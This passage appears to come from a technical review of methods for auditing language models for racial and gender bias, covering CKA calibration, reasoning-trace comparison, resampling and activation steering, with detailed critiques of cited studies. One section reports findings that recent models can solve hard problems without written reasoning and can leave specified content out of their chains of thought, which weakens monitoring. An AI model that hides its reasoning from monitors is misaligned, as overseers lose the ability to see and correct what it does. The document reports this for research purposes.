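3. Compute the same statistic again, including the search for the highest score.
4. Repeat this, for instance 200 times, and take a threshold τ that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
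5. Report (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), where *s* is the real score, or 0 if *s* is below τ.

If the threshold is 0.40 and the real score is 0.55, the calibrated score is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. Repeating the search in step 3 is essential because, in simulations with unrelated data, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest value still gave scores that rose with depth.

Gröger and colleagues used this calibration to test the claim that language models and vision models become more alike as they improve, which *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* had made two years earlier. They compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 images with captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. It stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbors and near 0.87 for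 CKNNA, the version of CKA restricted to close neighbors.

The researchers conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They also tested a version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances and found no alignment after calibration, so the models seem to agree on which items are neighbors but not on how far apart they are. Comparisons between language models and video models showed the same pattern. The evidence for convergence in the overall arrangement became much weaker but did not disappear, since the correlation of 0.45 is still positive.

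In a counterfactual audit, reporting only the layer with the lowest CKA, where the name appears to matter most, biases the score downward. Suppose the scores for placebo swaps average 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The lowest score among 48 independent layers would be about 0.97. A fair comparison therefore uses each swap's lowest-scoring layer, for the placebo swap as well as the race-associated one.

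### Why shuffling is the wrong test for counterfactual pairs

Permutation calibration tests whether two sets of activations are related at all. This is useful for comparing a language model with a vision model, whose activations may be unrelated. Both versions of a counterfactual prompt describe the same applications, so their activations are already known to be related, and almost any score beats a shuffled baseline.

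With 200 shuffles, *p* would be 1/201, the smallest possible value, in almost every audit. If the real score were 0.99 and the threshold 0.10, the calibrated score would be 0.989. This would show only that the model distinguishes between applications in a similar way under both sets of names, though an auditor might present it as proof that the model treats the two groups alike. It would leave open whether changing a name's racial association matters more than a paraphrase.

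It also doesn't work to swap names between the two sets at random, as in the sign-flip test, and check whether the real division gives an unusually low CKA. In the earlier example where changing the name halved the standard deviation along a credit direction, CKA was 0.86. Swapping the names in half the pairs mixes full and halved values in each set and lowers CKA to 0.69. The real sets therefore look unusually similar, even though the name has a strong and consistent effect. Random swaps can also hide a uniform shift, because each set then contains both shifted and unshifted applications, which lowers CKA just as moving a subset did for Davari and colleagues.

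A suitable test compares two CKA scores that differ only in the edit. The auditor starts with the applications under White-associated names and computes

ΔCKA = CKA(original, benign edit) − CKA(original, race-associated swap)

The benign edit can be a matched paraphrase or, better, a placebo swap with the same pattern of repeated names. Both scores should use the debiased estimator, the same applications, and either a layer chosen beforehand or the lowest layer for each. A positive difference means the race-associated swap rearranges the applications more than the benign edit does.

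To judge whether the difference could be due to chance, the auditor can resample the data many times and recompute the difference each time. Each resample should keep applications that share a name together, for the same reason that Gröger and colleagues require restricted shuffles for grouped data. Resampling also creates duplicates. The inner product between an application and its copy is high in both versions, which brings back the inflation that debiasing removed. Kutlu avoids this by weighting each item instead of counting duplicates as separate items.

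## Comparing reasoning traces

Comparing activations requires access to a model's weights, but anyone who can see the model's reasoning traces can compare the one for Emily's application with the one for Lakisha's. However, the two traces will almost always differ, even when the name doesn't affect the decision.

### Why traces differ when the attribute is irrelevant

A model writes its trace one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same prompt therefore produce different traces and sometimes different answers. For example, *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) studied ten maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved in 25–75% of attempts.

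Suppose a model approves an application with probability *p*, whichever name is on it. If an auditor generates one trace for each name, the two decisions differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 0.9 and 50% when *p* is 0.5. The auditor could mistake all of these differences for effects of the name.

Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling by always taking the most probable token. The same prompt gives the same trace every time, except when rounding changes which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. But if "First" has a probability of 0.301 and "Okay" has 0.300, changing the name in the prompt can reverse their order even if it barely affects the probabilities. Because the model generates each token based on those before it, the different opening can then affect the rest of the trace.

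Long reasoning traces have many chances to diverge. The traces in the study by Bogdan and colleagues averaged 4,208 tokens. If swapping the name had just a 0.1% chance of changing each token, two traces of that length would have a 98.5% chance of diverging somewhere. Some pairs would soon return to the same argument, but others would not.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured a similar sensitivity under greedy decoding. They deleted one sentence from a trace, kept all the others, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. In a problem about how far a runner sprints each week, they deleted "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which contained no information about the problem. The later sentence changed from "Each sprint is 60 meters" to one beginning "So first, maybe I should find". Each test question included one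 influential sentence by design, so the results don't show how often a deletion has this effect.

### Four ways to measure the difference

The simplest measures compare words. Word overlap, also called Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words that appear in both traces divided by the number that appear in either. Edit distance is the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one trace into the other. Auditors often divide this number by the length of the longer trace.

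Neither measure follows meaning. Take these three invented sentences:

- "The income is high enough to cover the loan."
- "The income is not high enough to cover the loan."
- "She earns plenty for these repayments."

The first two have a word overlap of 8/9 and an edit distance of 1, though they support opposite decisions. The first and third support the same decision, but their word overlap is 0 and their edit distance is 9. A difference in length also lowers word overlap. If all 100 distinct words in one trace appear in another that has 400, the overlap is still only 0.25. Auditors should also replace names and pronouns with neutral placeholders before comparing traces, or the traces will differ because each repeats its own applicant's name.

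Embedding similarity is meant to compare what the traces mean. An encoder turns each trace into a vector, and the similarity is the cosine between the vectors. As with activations, this cosine can be high even for unrelated texts. In the traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied, the median cosine between sentences was 0.8, so they counted two sentences as similar only if their cosine was above that.

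The baseline also depends on length. Suppose the encoder averages one vector per sentence, and each sentence vector has a component of length 1 for the topic and a component of length 1 for everything else. If the second components are all at right angles to each other, the cosine between two traces of *n* sentences is

cos = 1 / (1 + 1/*n*)

This gives a score of 0.50 for single sentences, 0.91 for traces of ten sentences and 0.99 for traces of a hundred, although the traces have nothing in common except the topic. Two long traces about the same mortgage application will therefore score close to 1 even if one argues for approval and the other for denial.

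A third approach is to code the content of the traces. People or a second model read each trace and record, for example, whether it mentions race, which financial factors it cites and whether it considers denying the loan. The results are easy to interpret. If 12% of the traces for White-associated names question the applicant's job security and 20% of those for Black-associated names do, the auditor knows what changed and by how much. The coders should not see the names, since knowing the group could affect their judgement.

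Coders also need to agree with each other more than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa measures this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of traces on which two coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each coder marks 5% of traces as biased and they agree on 90% of traces. Two coders marking 5% at random would agree on 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below 0 even though agreement is high.

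The fourth measure tracks the decision itself. The auditor cuts the trace off after a certain portion, adds text that ends the reasoning, and reads the model's probability of approving at that point. Repeating this at several depths for both prompts gives a series of gaps:

*G*ₖ = *P*ₖ(approve | Emily) − *P*ₖ(approve | Lakisha)

where *k* is the number of portions the model has been given. The series shows when the two decisions separate, which text similarity can't do. Opposite gaps cancel in the average of *G*ₖ over many applications, as opposite difference vectors do, so the auditor should also report the average of its absolute value.

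### Comparing many traces per prompt

All four measures need a baseline for how much traces vary anyway. With sampled traces, the auditor can generate, say, 20 for each prompt and compute

excess = average distance between prompts − average distance within prompts

The within-prompt average covers only pairs of different traces, because comparing a trace with itself gives 0 and would make the baseline too low. Suppose the edit distance, as a share of length, averages 0.70 among Emily's traces, 0.72 among Lakisha's and 0.73 between the two sets. The within-prompt average is 0.71, so the excess is 0.73 − 0.71 = 0.02. An auditor with only one trace per prompt would probably see a distance of around 0.73 and could not tell that nearly all of it was ordinary variation.

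To test whether the excess is larger than chance would produce, the auditor can shuffle the labels "Emily" and "Lakisha" among the traces for each application and recompute the excess many times. With enough traces, almost any edit would produce a statistically significant excess, so the auditor also needs to measure the excess for a matched paraphrase or a placebo swap for comparison.

The same design works for decisions, with approval rates in place of distances. With 50 traces per prompt and a true approval rate of 90%, the difference in approval rate between two names on a single application has a standard error of 6 percentage points. Averaging over 500 independent applications reduces this to about 0.3 points. So a few traces on each of many applications will usually measure the average effect better than many traces on each of a few. The auditor still needs at least two traces per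 prompt to measure the variation within a prompt.

Selecting the applications with the largest differences brings the noise back, because some of those differences are large only by chance. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in tests that change a prompt and measure the effect. It releases a "cross-fit" filter that makes the estimates more robust when noise dominates. In a name audit, cross-fitting would mean using half the traces to identify the applications that seem most affected and the other half to measure the effect on them.

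Greedy decoding produces only one trace per prompt, so the within-prompt variation is 0. The traces can still be unstable, but the auditor has to measure their instability with benign edits alone.

### Resampling from a given sentence

Suppose that Lakisha's trace includes the sentence "Her employment may be unstable" and ends in denial, while Emily's has no such sentence and ends in approval. The sentence may not have caused the denial, because the model might have denied the loan without it.

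One way to test whether a sentence matters is to force the model to answer just before it and again just after it, then compare the answers. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times at every sentence and found that calculations appeared to matter most. They argue that this test can mislead. If the model always performs an essential calculation late in its trace, forcing an answer any earlier gives a wrong result, even if an early planning sentence had already made the calculation inevitable. The test would then show that the calculation matters but miss the effect of the planning sentence that led to it.

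Their alternative is resampling, which lets the model finish its reasoning:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and generate 100 complete continuations, each with its own answer.
2. Cut it just after the sentence and generate another 100.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations whose next sentence differs in meaning from the original, because the others put the same point back.
4. Compare the answers in the two sets, using KL divergence.

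By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step influenced the answer more than sentences that stated facts or calculations. The results come from 20 traces on ten maths problems, and the pattern may be different for mortgage decisions.

For the sentence about employment, the auditor would compare approval rates with and without it. If the model approves in 62 of 100 continuations with the sentence and 70 of 100 without it, the difference is 8 points with a standard error of nearly 7, so even 200 continuations are too few to establish that the sentence affects approval. If it does, the auditor still has to show that the sentence appears more often in Lakisha's traces than in Emily's, and that a placebo swap does not produce the same increase.

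### Does reasoning create bias?

The largest of these comparisons, *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* by Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), tests whether models treat counterfactual pairs more or less alike when they reason first. It uses three open models with about 32 billion parameters (Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen) and three datasets of real people:

- Adult, where the model predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year and the pairs differ in sex.
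- COMPAS, where it predicts whether a defendant will re-offend within two years and the pairs differ in race, given as "White" or "Non-White".
- Credit, where it predicts whether someone will miss their next credit card payment and the pairs differ in sex.

Pan and colleagues used a fixed template to turn each of 5,000 records per dataset into a short description, then wrote a second version that changed only the attribute and any pronouns that depend on it. Each model answered yes or no to both versions, once after reasoning and once with an empty reasoning block that made it answer immediately. All runs used greedy decoding. They kept the 41,404 pairs that had a clear answer in all four runs. Most of the excluded pairs are from COMPAS, where the DeepSeek model usually refused to answer without reasoning.

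| | Same answer with reasoning | Different answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer without reasoning | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| Different answers without reasoning | 620 | 68 |

Reasoning resolved 620 disagreements and created 3,508, raising the flip rate from 1.7% to 8.6%. It created more than it resolved in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference in any of them. In a smaller repeat with a Gemma model and a Llama model, reasoning created 614 disagreements and resolved 82.

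To see when the answers separated, Pan and colleagues divided each trace into ten segments of equal length and measured the probability of "yes" after each one. Among the pairs with a new disagreement, the average gap between the two probabilities rose from 0.024 without reasoning to 0.835 at the end of the trace. Typically, one version kept its initial answer while the other moved steadily to the opposite one. Among the resolved pairs, the gap shrank from 0.143 to 0.022. Pan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model more confident in whichever answer it is already heading toward and amplifies any bias that enters the trace.

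The widening gap is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the pairs were grouped by whether their final answers differed. Any pair that starts with the same answer and ends with different ones has to separate along the way, whatever the cause. The size of the final gap shows that the models were confident in their opposite answers, but a model could become just as confident after a chance difference in its opening words.

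Reasoning moved 3,508 pairs from agreement to disagreement and 620 the other way, but far more pairs could move in the first direction, because 40,716 agreed before reasoning and only 688 disagreed. Of the pairs that had agreed, 8.6% disagreed after reasoning, as did 9.9% of those that had already disagreed. In the pooled data, then, a pair's chance of disagreeing after reasoning hardly depended on whether it had disagreed before.

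### How much is bias and how much is sensitivity?

Pan and colleagues' own calculation shows that the excess of created disagreements doesn't require any effect of sex or race. Let *p* be the probability that reasoning changes a "no" to a "yes", and *q* the probability that it changes a "yes" to a "no". If the two versions of a pair change independently, the expected numbers are

created = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (pairs that both began at no) + 2*q*(1 − *q*) × (pairs that both began at yes)

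resolved = [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)] × (pairs that began with different answers)

For Qwen3-32B on Adult, *p* is about 0.08 and *q* about 0.10. Both answers were no in 3,720 pairs and yes in 1,173, and the answers differed in 107. Independent changes would create 744 disagreements and resolve 18, but the actual changes created 362 and resolved 75. Across all nine settings, independent changes would create a total of about 12,900 disagreements and resolve about 190.

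The real traces were therefore much more alike than independent ones, as one would expect from nearly identical prompts. But a model that ignored sex and race could still create far more disagreements than it resolved. Reasoning changed 29% of all "no" answers to "yes", so a little instability is enough to make thousands of pairs disagree. These changes were also almost equally common for the two groups, with *p* and *q* differing by less than 2 percentage points in every setting.

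Bias should be easier to see in the direction of the disagreements. If the disagreements came only from general sensitivity, each group should get the "yes" in about half of them.

| Model | Dataset | Disagreements created | "Yes" only for the man or White person | "Yes" only for the woman or non-White person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Adult | 362 | 186 | 176 |
| Qwen3 | COMPAS | 344 | 170 | 174 |
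| Qwen3 | Credit | 105 | 61 | 44 |
| QwQ | Adult | 443 | 231 | 212 |
| QwQ | COMPAS | 351 | 82 | 269 |
| QwQ | Credit | 595 | 232 | 363 |
| DeepSeek | Adult | 646 | 337 | 309 |
| DeepSeek | COMPAS | 179 | 63 | 116 |
| DeepSeek | Credit | 483 | 276 | 207 |
| All | | 3,508 | 1,638 | 1,870 |

The totals in the last row are hard to interpret because "yes" predicts a favorable outcome on Adult (a high income) and an unfavorable one on the other two datasets (re-offending or default). The individual settings are more informative. Five of the nine splits, including all three on Adult, are compatible with 50/50 odds. The other four are too uneven for that, even after correcting for nine tests.

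The clearest case is QwQ on COMPAS. In 269 of the 351 new disagreements, the model predicted that the defendant would re-offend only when the description said "Non-White". The gap between its rates of "yes" for the two groups was 0.3 percentage points without reasoning and 3.7 points with it. The DeepSeek model's new disagreements on COMPAS were mostly in the same direction. On Credit, however, QwQ more often predicted default only for the woman, and the DeepSeek model only for the man.

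A rough estimate of the one-sided part is the absolute difference between the last two columns. Summed over the nine settings, it is 518, or 15% of the disagreements created. About 140 would be expected by chance if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way. The other 85% are consistent with general sensitivity, but they could still include bias. If a model favoured men in some occupations and women in others, the two effects would cancel in these counts. Pan and colleagues also say that the balanced settings are not free of bias, and they give a pair from Adult in which Qwen3's reasoning is openly gendered. The example shows that reasoning can create a biased disagreement, but not how often it does.

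A benign edit would help separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't include one. Greedy decoding rules out sampling noise, as Pan and colleagues argue, but it doesn't rule out sensitivity to small changes of wording. They could have added a year to each person's age, for example, and counted the disagreements again. If that also produced about 3,500 disagreements, most of the original ones would probably have little to do with sex or race. The one-sided results need the same check, because an unusual phrase such as "Non-White person" might shift the answers partly through its wording.

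### What a trace can leave out

A trace can also omit whatever caused the decision. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between what steps a model took, which it calls "process", and why it gave its answer, which it calls "influence". Auditing for bias requires knowing the influence, and a trace can list every step of the affordability calculation without revealing it.

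Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, looked for biased reasoning directly. They gave five open models questions about gender stereotypes, with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step". The right answer was always that one can't tell. The instruction had inconsistent effects. It raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 76% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one benchmark, but lowered it from 85% to 68% for QwQ, a model trained to reason, on another.

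Three of the researchers then coded 257 traces for seven features, such as logical correctness and explicit gender bias, with an average kappa of 0.63. They trained classifiers on these labels and applied them to 27,308 more traces. Explicit bias was one of several features that accompanied biased answers. In other cases the model chose an answer that contradicted its own reasoning, focused on the grammar of the question, or replaced the facts in the prompt with its own. Statements of bias appeared on only one of the four benchmarks, although biased answers occurred on all of them. On StereoSet, for instance, Qwen2.5-32B still chose a gendered answer to 31% of the questions after reasoning, but its traces contained no prejudiced statements.

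Pearman and colleagues also trained probes on activations from the traces and concluded that gender bias remains in the model's representations after reasoning. But the probes predicted which type of answer the model would choose, and they could do this whether or not gender bias caused the answer.

Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in hiring, where interview rates differed by race and gender in ways the reasoning traces did not reveal.

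Readers can also misjudge which parts of a trace mattered. Levy and colleagues showed 80 people traces for simple maths problems and asked them which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if deleted. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, although they all had university degrees and the problems were easy for educated adults. Someone reading a mortgage trace may pick out the sentence that would have persuaded a human underwriter, and they can only check whether it affected the model by resampling.

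One can test whether traces are informative by using them to make predictions. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. One set of cues changed the answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 35% of cases and another set in 16%. A second model then read the question and answer, and predicted what gpt-oss would have answered without the cue, both with and without access to the trace. If the trace doesn't improve the prediction, it gave the second model no useful information about the cue's influence.

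An auditor could do the same with names, by asking a second model to read Emily's trace and predict the decision for Lakisha. Accuracy would be a poor score for this. The name changed the decision in only 22 of the 1,500 mortgage pairs, so always predicting "no change" would be right 98.5% of the time. Hase and Potts use the geometric mean of two rates:

G-mean = √(share of real changes predicted × share of non-changes predicted)

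Always predicting "no change" scores √(0 × 1) = 0. In the study, training models to write more informative traces helped considerably with cues in favour of an answer, but the improvement did not carry over to cues against one. A developer who trains a model to disclose one kind of influence therefore can't assume that it will disclose others.

### Traces from current models

Developers and governments study traces mainly to catch AI agents that misbehave. They call a model "monitorable" if an observer can tell what it is doing from its actions or reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer traces were typically easier to monitor.

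More recent evidence is less encouraging. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

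One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the institute found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, problems that would take a strong maths competitor about 40 minutes. The limit for the models it had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Another property is that models have had little control over what their traces contain. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described this control as low across leading models. By December, the institute found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that these tests used explicit instructions and don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

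OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links both trends to how developers train models. Models that predict text better after their initial training can solve more problems without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the trace. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

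The first trend matters less for a mortgage audit because models don't need written reasoning to make these decisions. Gemma-3-12B-IT, a much weaker model than GPT-6 Astra, made each decision in the mortgage experiment with a single letter. If such a model writes a trace, its activations still contain whatever would have determined its immediate answer, and this can affect the decision without appearing in the text.

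## Testing whether an internal difference affects the decision

To test whether an internal difference between two prompts affects the answer, a researcher has to change the activations while the model runs and check whether the answer changes. Comparing activations or reasoning traces can't establish that the difference matters to the answer.

### Swapping, steering and subspace edits

Activation swapping, usually called activation patching, replaces an activation in the model's run on one prompt with the corresponding activation from its run on the other. An auditor could save the activation at layer 24 and the final token of Lakisha's application, then substitute it for the one in Emily's run. The later layers run as usual. If Emily's approval becomes a denial, the substituted activation carried something that affects the decision. Smaller effects can change the gap between the scores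 for A and B without changing the decision.

Replacing an activation with itself tests the code, because it must change nothing. Changing the name in the prompt gives the total effect, with which the effects of other replacements can be compared. In the mortgage experiment, changing the name changed the decision in 22 of 1,500 pairs.

A small total effect can hide larger effects that cancel out. Suppose the name lowers the gap by 0.4 through one attention head and raises it by 0.4 through another. Changing the name in the prompt then leaves the gap unchanged, but swapping only the first head's output lowers it by 0.4. Tripathy and Buckmann argue that the model suppresses racial information instead of lacking it, and swaps like this would test that claim directly.

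Steering adds a vector to the activation:

*h*′ = *h* + αμ

In the mortgage experiment, μ is the average activation for Black-associated names minus the average for White-associated names. Setting the strength α to 1 adds μ at its natural size, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction.

A subspace edit changes only part of the activation. If *P* is the projection onto the chosen subspace, then transplanting that part of Lakisha's activation into Emily's gives

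*h*′ = *h*(Emily) − *P* *h*(Emily) + *P* *h*(Lakisha)

If the two activations are (3, 5) and (1, 9) and the subspace is the first coordinate, replacing the first activation's value in that subspace with the second's gives (1, 5). It is difficult to find a subspace that encodes race and little else.

### Does the mortgage model amplify race?

Tripathy and Buckmann's case for hidden bias starts from the length of μ, which rises to about 1,200 while approval rates stay almost equal and the cosine stays near 1. They describe this as the model amplifying a demographic signal. But they also report that μ is about 1% of the size of a typical activation both at layer 24, where they say the divergence begins to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks. This means that μ grew roughly in proportion to the residual stream activations between those layers.

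The growth in the difference's raw length after layer 24 isn't evidence that the model gives race more and more weight, though there may still be some amplification. At the final token the difference starts at exactly zero, so before layer 24 it must have grown relative to the activations. Later layers must also have added to it, because otherwise its share would have shrunk as the residual stream grew in length. That share is rounded to "about 1%", which could hide a modest rise.

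There is a similar problem with the fall from 1,200 to about 8 at the last layer, which Tripathy and Buckmann interpret as a final "fail-safe" that suppresses the racial difference. They ran the model with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which normally returns the last layer's activations after the model's final normalization. That step rescales an activation with 3,840 coordinates to a length of about 62, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. If μ is 1% of the activations and has length 1,200, the activations have a length of around 120,000, so the rescaling alone could shrink μ by a factor of about 1,900. Comparing the relative distance before and after this step would show whether the model suppresses the difference.

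### Steering the mortgage decisions

For the steering tests, Tripathy and Buckmann used 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 of the applications with White-associated names and 31 of those with Black-associated names. They added multiples of μ at every second layer, with strengths from 5 to 40. Steering the 32 approved White-associated applications toward the Black-associated average had little effect in early and late layers. In layers 18 to 24, a strength of 40 turned almost all the approvals into denials.

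They then tried cross-layer steering, which takes μ from a late layer and adds it at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 flipped every approval at a strength of just 10. They conclude that the late-layer difference is a racial signal relevant to the decision rather than accumulated noise, and that the model learns not to use it in late layers.

We would expect late steering to fail even if the model had not learned to ignore race, though, because the average gap between A and B is nearly the same for both groups of names. At the last layer, this gap is roughly a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The same weighted sum of μ must therefore be close to zero, so adding even a large multiple of μ may barely change the decision. This reasoning should hold approximately a layer or two earlier.

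Tripathy and Buckmann found that the shorter vectors from their within-group placebo swaps flipped far fewer approvals, and they take this as confirmation that the steering effect depends on race.

### The vectors had different lengths

All of these comparisons use the same values of α for vectors of different lengths, so they vary the size of the disturbance along with its direction. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, avoids this by reporting the length of the added vector as a share of *r*, the average activation length at the layer where it is added:

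η = |α| ‖μ‖ / *r*

At layer 24, a strength of 40 means η = 40 × 1%, or 40% of the activation's length. Raj uses 20% when testing how steering for one behaviour affects others.

The table uses two invented ratios to show how much the lengths could matter. It assumes that the placebo vector is a quarter as long as the race vector, and that activations are four times as long at layer 46 as at layer 24.

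| Vector added at layer 24 | Strength 1 | Strength 10 | Strength 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race vector from layer 24 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| Placebo vector from layer 24 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Race vector from layer 46 | 4% | 40% | 160% |

With these lengths, all three findings would follow if any vector flipped an approval once it reached 40% of the activation's length, whatever its direction. The layer-24 race vector reaches 40% at strength 40, the layer-46 vector reaches it at strength 10, and the placebo vector never does. The true lengths may not fit this rule as well, but the published comparisons can't rule it out. Rescaling every vector to the same length before adding it would fix this problem. The study reports no results for random vectors of equal length, which would be the most direct test.

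Even if the vectors had equal lengths, the cross-layer result would be partly ambiguous. The residual stream is a running sum, so the difference at layer 46 is the difference at layer 24 plus whatever the layers in between added. The layer-46 vector may therefore work at layer 24 because it contains the layer-24 vector, which was already known to work there. Subtracting the layer-24 vector from the layer-46 vector and steering with the remainder would test whether the later layers added anything relevant.

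The length of the placebo vector is hard to interpret because the study reports only that both names in a placebo pair came from the same racial group. If both were drawn at random from the same 15 names, each name would appear about equally often on both sides and its effect would nearly cancel out. The noise floor would then be about 1/39 of a typical difference, compared with about a quarter for two fixed sets of 15 names. A fair placebo needs two fixed sets of White-associated names, each as large as the sets in the main comparison.

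### Asymmetry and differences between models

Tripathy and Buckmann also found that steering was much less effective in other directions. Pushing denied Black-associated applications toward the White-associated average produced few approvals. They interpret this as a directional bias that an audit of outputs would miss.

Denials may instead have been harder to reverse because they were further from the threshold. Suppose the approved applications have a gap of 1 and the denied ones a gap of −3. If steering one way lowers the gap by 2 and steering the other way raises it by 2, every approval flips and no denial does, even though the gap changes by the same amount in both directions. Reporting the average change in the gap in each direction would distinguish the two explanations.

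The study's design also includes a better comparison, which steers approved applications from each group toward the other group's average. Tripathy and Buckmann say that steering is markedly less effective when both the group and the direction are reversed. But almost any vector that affects the gap will tend to lower it when added and raise it when subtracted, so the asymmetry is evidence of racial bias only if it is larger than the asymmetries of random vectors.

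The results for other models give another reason for caution. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also made equal decisions for the two groups, and μ again grew with depth. But steering worked best in later layers and on applications with Black-associated names, the reverse of Gemma's pattern. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that each model suppresses race in its own way, but the reversal would also be expected if the sign of μ's effect on the decision were arbitrary in each model.

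In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering produced no reliable flips. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of A and B fell below 50%, so the model was no longer following the instruction to answer with one of those letters. The forced-choice format can hide this problem. If steering gives A a probability of 3%, B 4% and other text 93%, the experiment still records a denial. An auditor should set a minimum combined probability in advance and exclude answers below it.

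### Which controls a steering test needs

Each control deals with a different alternative explanation.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | Any disturbance of this size changes the decision |
| Placebo vectors of equal length | Any difference between two sets of names changes the decision |
| Exchanged answer letters | The vector favours the letter B, whatever B means |
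| Combined probability of valid answers | The model no longer follows the instruction |
| Unrelated tasks | The intervention damages the model in general |

Random vectors are worth testing because their effects are hard to predict. Raj used learned vectors to steer four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters toward or away from seven behaviours, such as flattering the user or refusing requests. The learned vectors shifted the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average. Random vectors had almost no effect, whether they matched the learned vectors in length or in how much they disrupted unrelated prompts.

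Huang and colleagues got the opposite result with their cognitive-bias directions. They compared each learned direction with 100 random vectors of equal length. In all eight combinations of direction and model, the learned and random vectors reduced measured bias by statistically indistinguishable amounts. In the most favourable case, the learned direction lowered the bias score by 0.116 and the random ones by 0.087. Without the random vectors, they could have reported finding and removing the model's representation of bias. Similarly, *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that several vectors for diagnosing pneumonia did not clearly differ from 20 random ones.

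A random vector also has weaknesses as a control, because in thousands of dimensions it is nearly at right angles to μ and mostly points along directions in which real activations hardly vary. One remedy is to draw random vectors with the same covariance as the activations, as *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does for part of its analysis. Placebo vectors address these weaknesses more fully, because they come from real differences between names.

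Another common control is to reverse the difference vectors of randomly chosen pairs before averaging, as in the sign-flip test. This works for testing the length of an average, but it can fail if the researcher then rescales the result. Suppose 100 pairs all have the same difference vector μ, and the random draw reverses 45 of them. The average is (55 − 45)/100 × μ, or 0.1μ. Rescaling it to the original length gives μ again, so the control is identical to the vector being tested.

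*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that sign-randomized vectors can closely resemble the target vector in Qwen3-14B. A quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the target, and every one that outperformed the target's average effect had a cosine above 0.80. An auditor who uses sign-randomized vectors as a control should report their cosines with the target.

Exchanging the answer letters in a multiple-choice test helps show whether a steering vector tracks an answer's meaning or its letter. Gao and colleagues built steering vectors from questions about whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, with the answers labelled A, B and C. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. In all five rearrangements, the vectors pushed the model towards the target answer's original letter more strongly than towards the answer itself. In two of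 the five, they pushed the model away from the target answer. The effect appeared mainly in later layers. It also varied by task, and on a dataset of moral judgements the vectors mostly followed the answer's meaning rather than its letter.

The mortgage vector is less exposed to this problem, since it comes from changing the applicant's name, which usually didn't change the answer letter. But the model still answers with a letter, and it can favor one letter regardless of the application. Tripathy and Buckmann note that the version of Gemma without instruction tuning approved every application, probably because A is a more common token than B. Repeating the steering with A for denial and B for approval would test for this with little extra work. So would asking for a score from 0 to 9, since they already found that the model responds sensibly to credit scores in that format.

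A model can pass these tests and still not work normally. Raj chose steering strengths that lowered scores on three standard benchmarks by no more than 3 percentage points, but at those strengths, accuracy on a separate set of maths problems fell by about 10 points on average. The effects also didn't always carry over from multiple choice to free text. Steering for more or less flattery worked in both formats, but in free text, steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both slightly increased it.

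### Why a steering effect doesn't show use

Even with every control in place, steering tests only whether later layers respond to a direction. An auditor usually wants to know whether that response affects ordinary decisions, which also depends on how far real prompts move the activations along the direction.

Suppose an approved application has a gap of 2, and adding 40μ is just enough to bring the gap to 0. If the response is proportional, adding μ at its natural size lowers the gap by 2/40 = 0.05. Steering with 40μ flips this application and every approval with a smaller gap, while changing the name flips only those with a gap below 0.05. Steering could therefore reverse nearly all of a model's approvals even if changing the name reverses almost none.

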